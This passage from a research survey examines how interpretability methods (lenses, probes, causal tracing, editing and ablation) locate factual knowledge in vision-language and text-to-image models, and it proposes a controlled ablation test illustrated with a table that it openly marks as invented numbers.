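*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al., 2025) found an even larger gap in seven VLMs, including GPT-4V. The study kept a question only if the model could name the pictured thing, could answer correctly given both the name and the picture, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless picture. Accuracy was 84.7% with the name and a meaningless picture, and 42.1% with the real picture and no name. The selection partly explains the high accuracy with names, but it also makes it unlikely that the models lacked the facts.

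They then applied the logit lens to the final position in a LLaVA model. They had converted the questions to multiple choice, so the lens tracked the probability of the letter the model would choose. When the model answered correctly, this probability began to rise earlier and ended higher than when it answered incorrectly. Most of the increase for correct answers came in layers 15 to 25.

Ashok and colleagues connect this to earlier work suggesting that these layers are especially important for storing facts. But the lens shows only when the model settles on a letter, not when it recognises a landmark or which weights supply the fact.

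A linear probe on layer 20 was more useful for detecting failures. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers with at least 92.6% accuracy on the four datasets built for the study, but only 64.3% on OK-VQA, a more varied set of questions.

### How much depends on recognition

All these comparisons leave out entities that the model doesn't recognise. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (November 2026), Min, Kim and colleagues found that recognition is the main bottleneck for newer VLMs that write out long reasoning before they answer. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions, and used a language model to judge from the reasoning behind each wrong answer whether the VLM had identified the right entity.

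On average, 76.3% of the errors came from misidentifying the entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. So in roughly two-thirds of all errors, the model misidentified the entity in the picture but answered correctly when given its name.

Distinctive details helped the model recognize entities far more than general descriptions did. In a painting of two saints, for example, a pair of keys points to Saint Peter. Inserting such a clue into faulty reasoning before the model proposed a wrong entity raised recognition by 13.3 percentage points, while inserting an additional general description raised it by 2.1 points.

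Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, reached a different conclusion four months earlier. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on questions from PopVQA and sorted the results as follows:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the entity | 9% to 23% |
| It recognises the entity but fails even when the question names it | 37% to 38% |
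| It recognises the entity and answers only when the question names it | 14% to 21% |

The researchers defined recognition differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Vo and colleagues asked the model whether the picture showed a certain entity, and it had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones, which is easier than coming up with the name. The models with written reasoning can also name the entity before they recall the fact, which should leave fewer errors in the second step. The two groups also used different questions.

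Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict these results before the model answered. Embeddings at the last visual token best predicted recognition, and those at the end of the prompt best predicted a correct answer. But no probe could reliably distinguish, from the embeddings, facts the model lacked from facts it failed to retrieve. The best one scored 53.5 on a measure where chance was 49.8.

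### What came from text readouts

Almost none of these findings came from attaching words to internal embeddings:

| Source | Evidence about facts | Use of text readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Causal tracing, attention measurements and editing | None |
| Cohen and colleagues | Patching visual tokens and comparing answers | None |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Attribution patching, probes and patching MLP outputs | None, although they measured the similarity of visual tokens to word embeddings |
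| Ashok and colleagues | Comparing answers, and probes | The logit lens showed when the model settled on an answer |
| Min and colleagues | Written reasoning, read by a language model | None, because the reasoning is the model's output |
| Vo and colleagues | Comparing answers, and probes | None |

Text readouts could still help with the first step by showing whether the delay is in recognising a landmark or in passing on its identity. For example, a lens might return the landmark's name at a visual token before the name becomes readable at the question tokens, which would suggest that the delay is in passing it on.

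### Why naming the entity doesn't locate the fact

Even a correct name wouldn't show where the model stores the architect. *MicroLens* (2026) shows that an entity's apparent location can depend on the lens, using the text-only prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma-3-4B has to work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin. The Jacobian lens found "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, but the logit lens found it there only from layer 22. Two researchers using different lenses would therefore place the same entity 15 layers apart.

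Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the embedding at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", which shows that the model uses the state it has identified. The edit changed only the state, so the link from California to Sacramento most likely came from weights that processed the embedding afterwards. At the final position, the state usually became readable with the Jacobian lens before the capital, at median layers of 23 and 27 respectively. But these layers show only when each name becomes readable at that position, and an earlier layer at another position could have supplied the capital.

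In the LLaVA models, the order may be reversed. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, the tower becomes recognisable in the middle layers, but the weights that link it to its architect are in the early layers. A researcher who found the tower's name at layer 18 and searched for the fact from that layer onwards would then miss those weights.

Some researchers treat the location of a concept in a model as evidence about where the model stores facts. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference between embeddings for pictures with and without a thing such as a cat. They added this difference to the residual stream one layer at a time and checked whether the model then mentioned a cat. The edit worked in only a few layers for physical objects, but in more layers for abstract concepts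 such as justice. They take this as support for the idea that MLPs in specific layers store knowledge about entities.

However, the result depends on the measure. On a scale from 0 (the effect is concentrated in one layer) to 1 (the effect is the same in every layer), objects scored 0.07 when the researchers counted how often the model mentioned them, but 0.93 when they measured how much the edit raised the score of the object's name. The experiments also tested only whether the model mentioned a cat, not whether it could recall any fact about cats.

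## Testing whether the described place holds the knowledge

Suppose a method such as TextSpan labels an attention head "clocks". To conclude that what the model knows about clocks is stored in this head and nowhere else, a researcher would have to show four things:

1. The head's output contains information about clocks.
2. The model relies on that output when it deals with clocks.
3. The head's own weights supply the information, so the head isn't just passing on what an earlier layer computed.
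4. No other part of the network holds a copy.

The label is evidence only for the first. The other three can each fail even if the label is correct.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

Veikherman and colleagues used a text readout to estimate that most errors of two VLMs occur even though the visual tokens contain the right answer. For a question about the colour of a car, their probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the car's outline. At each layer, it counts how many of the other colours rank below the correct one. A small classifier combines the results from all layers to predict whether the tokens contain the correct colour, and a second classifier checks for evidence of the car.

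Such a probe can miss evidence or find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and d the share in which the probe detects it. They measured this share again after blurring everything around the object (d₊) and after adding noise to the object (d₋). The bounds are

1 − (1 − d) / (1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊

The lower bound assumes only that when the evidence is truly missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does in the noisy pictures. Errors without evidence make up a share 1 − μ of all errors, so those in which the probe also finds nothing make up at least (1 − μ)(1 − d₋). The probe finds nothing in 1 − d of all errors, so 1 − d ≥ (1 − μ)(1 − d₋), which gives μ ≥ 1 − (1 − d)/(1 − d₋). For LLaVA, d was 0.844, and the published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the probe found nothing in about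 69% of the noisy pictures, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. The upper bound rests on a similar assumption, but it rules out little because blurring the surroundings barely increased detection.

The assumption could be wrong. A probe might predict "yellow" from signs of a banana even when the embeddings contain nothing about this banana's colour. Noise also weakens the signs of the banana, so the probe would do this less often with the noisy pictures than with the original ones, and the lower bound would be too high. The probe also has an advantage over the model, because the researchers give it the object's location.

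Their intervention doesn't depend on the assumption. They multiplied the attention weights on the object's visual tokens by about 7.4 (before rescaling) in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. It also made 4.7% of correct answers wrong, as they had chosen the strength to keep this below 5%. Some of the unused information is therefore usable.

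So a lens can correctly return "red" for a traffic light that the model calls green. The questions covered only colour, material and shape, so the share of unused information could be quite different for other attributes, such as a landmark's identity.

### Layers that can do without the picture

Information can also stay readable after the model has stopped using it. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models* (Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues, October 2026) tested where VLMs need to process visual tokens. Each layer uses seven weight matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. The researchers replaced the outputs of all seven at the visual tokens with averages from 100 examples, so that every visual token received the same values. They left the residual stream in place and processed the text tokens as usual.

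The replacement started at the first layer and expanded one layer at a time, then did the same from the last layer backwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA models, accuracy hardly changed while the replacement covered only early layers or only late ones. It fell sharply once the replacement reached the middle layers, roughly 14 to 21 in Qwen. Replacing the same outputs at text tokens lowered accuracy at most depths.

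Chowdhury and colleagues used this to make models faster. For each benchmark, they skipped the layers where replacement had lowered accuracy by at most 3% on a small validation set. Across four VLMs, this cut computation by 55% and kept about 94% of the accuracy. The loss varied by task: LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.1% on questions about whether an object was in the picture, and from 60.1% to 52.4% on questions about printed text.

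The replaced outputs include the keys and values that attention heads at other positions use to retrieve information from visual tokens, so in the skipped layers those heads can't retrieve anything specific to the picture. A lens may still return "clock" for a visual token near the end of the network, but by then the model's output hardly depends on that information.

Information can pass through the early layers because the residual stream carries the image encoder's output to the middle layers, even when the layers in between add only averages. This fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that visual tokens can skip LLaVA's first few layers.

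The result from Chowdhury and colleagues may not hold for factual recall, because their benchmark questions are mostly about what the picture shows. A model could need its early layers to recall a building's architect but not to find a clock in the picture. Venhoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B does rely on early layers at the visual tokens when it answers factual questions about a pictured entity.

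### When a random place works just as well

Researchers often confirm a location by editing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much such an edit proves. They used Alpaca-7B, a text-only model, and an earlier method that locates "truthfulness" in the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguish true from false answers.

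With the earlier method's own edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, editing the 16 selected heads made the model clearly more truthful, while editing random sets of 16 often had no noticeable effect. This difference is weaker evidence for the location than it looks, because random heads did about as well as the selected ones when Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best possible edit at each set. Both nearly matched training that could change all the heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched that training on their own, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true from false answers.

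A successful edit therefore shows that a place can control a behaviour, and many places may be able to do that. A comparison with random places helps only if the random places are edited equally well. However, a trained edit can add something that was never there, so the experiment doesn't show that the five heads held copies of the same knowledge. Truthfulness is also a very general property, and a head that handles something as specific as clocks may have fewer substitutes.

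### Does tracing find the right layer to edit?

The best-known evidence against locating facts by causal tracing is the 2023 study of GPT-J. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared the tracing effect of a layer with the success of an edit there, one fact at a time. The main editing method was ROME, which changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. The measure of success was

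rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 achieves 0.81 of a possible 0.90 increase, so it scores 0.9. If tracing found the layer that stores a fact, edits should score higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

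ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict and might make the comparison uninformative. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer left much more of the variance unexplained, and tracing still accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points of it.

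The researchers suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds the embeddings that carry information about a fact, while editing finds places where a change can override that information. They propose that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. This defence seems right to me as far as tracing is concerned, but it also means that a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found.

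Tracing did help in choosing which token to target. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average with that token than with another. The study is also limited to short English prompts and two fairly small text-only models.

Results from multimodal models are mixed. Basu, Grayson and colleagues traced knowledge in LLaVA to early layers, but edits to middle and late layers also had some success. In a text-to-image model, tracing identified the only layer where an edit worked.

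### Where image generators keep a style

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced concepts through Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They corrupted the words for a concept, such as "Van Gogh", then restored each layer in turn and used CLIP to score how closely the resulting image matched the original prompt.

In the UNet, the network that removes noise from the picture, layers in many places could restore a concept, and which layers did so depended on the kind of concept. For example, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the CLIP text encoder, the only place that mattered for all four kinds was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the concept's name.

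The researchers then changed the output matrix of that layer so that "Van Gogh" produced roughly what "painting" normally produces. The edit uses the same kind of formula as the LLaVA edit and takes less than a second. Such edits removed styles and objects, and removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact. They could also update facts. After the researchers updated who the US president was, the pictures' CLIP similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in any of the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers had no such effect. This supports tracing better than the GPT-J results do, although the comparison left out the MLPs.

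The result did not carry over to the newer models SD-XL and DeepFloyd. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single decisive place in the text encoders of either model. They therefore tested the cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same prompt. They gave a few neighbouring layers a version of the prompt without the concept and checked whether the concept disappeared from the picture.

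In SD-XL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control a style, an object or a fact. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from several models and confirmed the expected change in 92.6% of cases. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. Layers starting at 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, and layers starting at 12 controlled who appeared as the US president.

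This result does not necessarily contradict the 2023 study, in which cross-attention layers mostly did not matter. Restoring a single layer tests whether that layer is sufficient, while withholding a word from a few layers tests whether those layers are necessary, so the two methods can locate knowledge in different parts of the same network.

Editing the identified cross-attention layers removed styles and objects and updated facts in every model tested except DeepFloyd. The researchers attribute the failure to its text encoder, which spreads information about a name over several tokens, while the edit changes only one. If so, the edit failed because of its method, even though it targeted the right layers. They also switched off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the style layers of Stable Diffusion. This removed an artist's style but lowered image quality, probably because those neurons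 also serve other purposes.

Newer image generators replace the UNet with a transformer. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of them in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. They ranked each model's blocks (layers) by how much the words naming a concept contribute to the image patches through attention, then withheld those words from the highest-ranked blocks. In PixArt-α, withholding them from four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's around 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did.

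Zarei and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the located blocks disturbs unrelated pictures less than fine-tuning all of them. This comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen blocks would work as well.

All these methods follow the words of the prompt, so they can show where the image network receives "Van Gogh" but not which weights turn the name into swirling brushstrokes. The edits don't identify those weights either, because making "Van Gogh" behave like "painting" stops the prompt from calling up the style, but the network may still be able to produce it. Similarly, for individual training images that a model has memorised, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding Dori* that removing the weights thought to hold the images only hid them, and concluded that this kind of memory is not confined to one place.

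### A test with three ablations

To test a label, a researcher can compare the labelled component with two controls. Random components show how much damage any ablation of that size does. Components labelled for another concept show whether the effect is specific to the label. The TextSpan and INViTE experiments used only random controls, while Yamamoto and colleagues also tested components chosen for a different property. For eight heads labelled "clocks" in a VLM, the procedure could be:

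1. Fix the set of eight heads before looking at any results on the test questions.
2. Draw 20 random sets of eight heads from the same layers, and choose eight heads labelled "boats".
3. Mean-ablate one set at a time.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy on questions about clocks, questions about boats and unrelated questions.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the loss in percentage points compared with the intact model.

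| Heads ablated (invented data) | Clock questions | Boat questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labelled "clocks" | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Eight random, average of 20 sets | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Eight labelled "boats" | 3 | 24 | 2 |

A single number can summarise the comparison with random heads:

specific loss = (target loss − random target loss) − (unrelated loss − random unrelated loss)

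For the "clocks" heads, the specific loss is (28 − 4) − (2 − 3) = 25 points. For the "boats" heads on clock questions, it is (3 − 4) − (2 − 3) = 0. The model therefore relies on the "clocks" heads for clock questions, and disabling heads with a different label doesn't produce the same loss. If disabling the "clocks" heads had also lowered the score on unrelated questions by 26 points, their specific loss would be (28 − 4) − (26 − 3) = 1, and the label would explain almost none of the damage.

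The 20 random sets also show how easily chance could produce the result. If the labelled set were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 probability of causing the largest loss on clock questions. An average over the random sets would hide whether any of them caused a larger loss than the labelled set, so the researcher should also report the largest loss from any random set.

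A small drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because backup heads might have taken over. To check for this, the researcher can ablate the "clocks" heads together with the next most closely matching heads. If ablating either group alone lowers the score by 3 points, but ablating both lowers it by 30, the groups probably back each other up.

Even a large specific loss shows only that the model uses the heads. To find out whether a component adds knowledge, the researcher must compare its input with its output. This is easiest for an MLP, which reads from only one position, and for a fact that the picture doesn't show. Suppose an MLP seems to supply the names of buildings' architects. The researcher trains one probe to name the architect from the embedding just before the MLP and another from the embedding just after it, then tests both on buildings that were not in the training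 data. With 20 equally common architects, guessing would be right 5% of the time. If (again with invented numbers) the first probe scored 6% and the second 60%, the MLP's weights would probably be adding the name. If both scored 60%, the name would already have been in the embedding before it reached the MLP.
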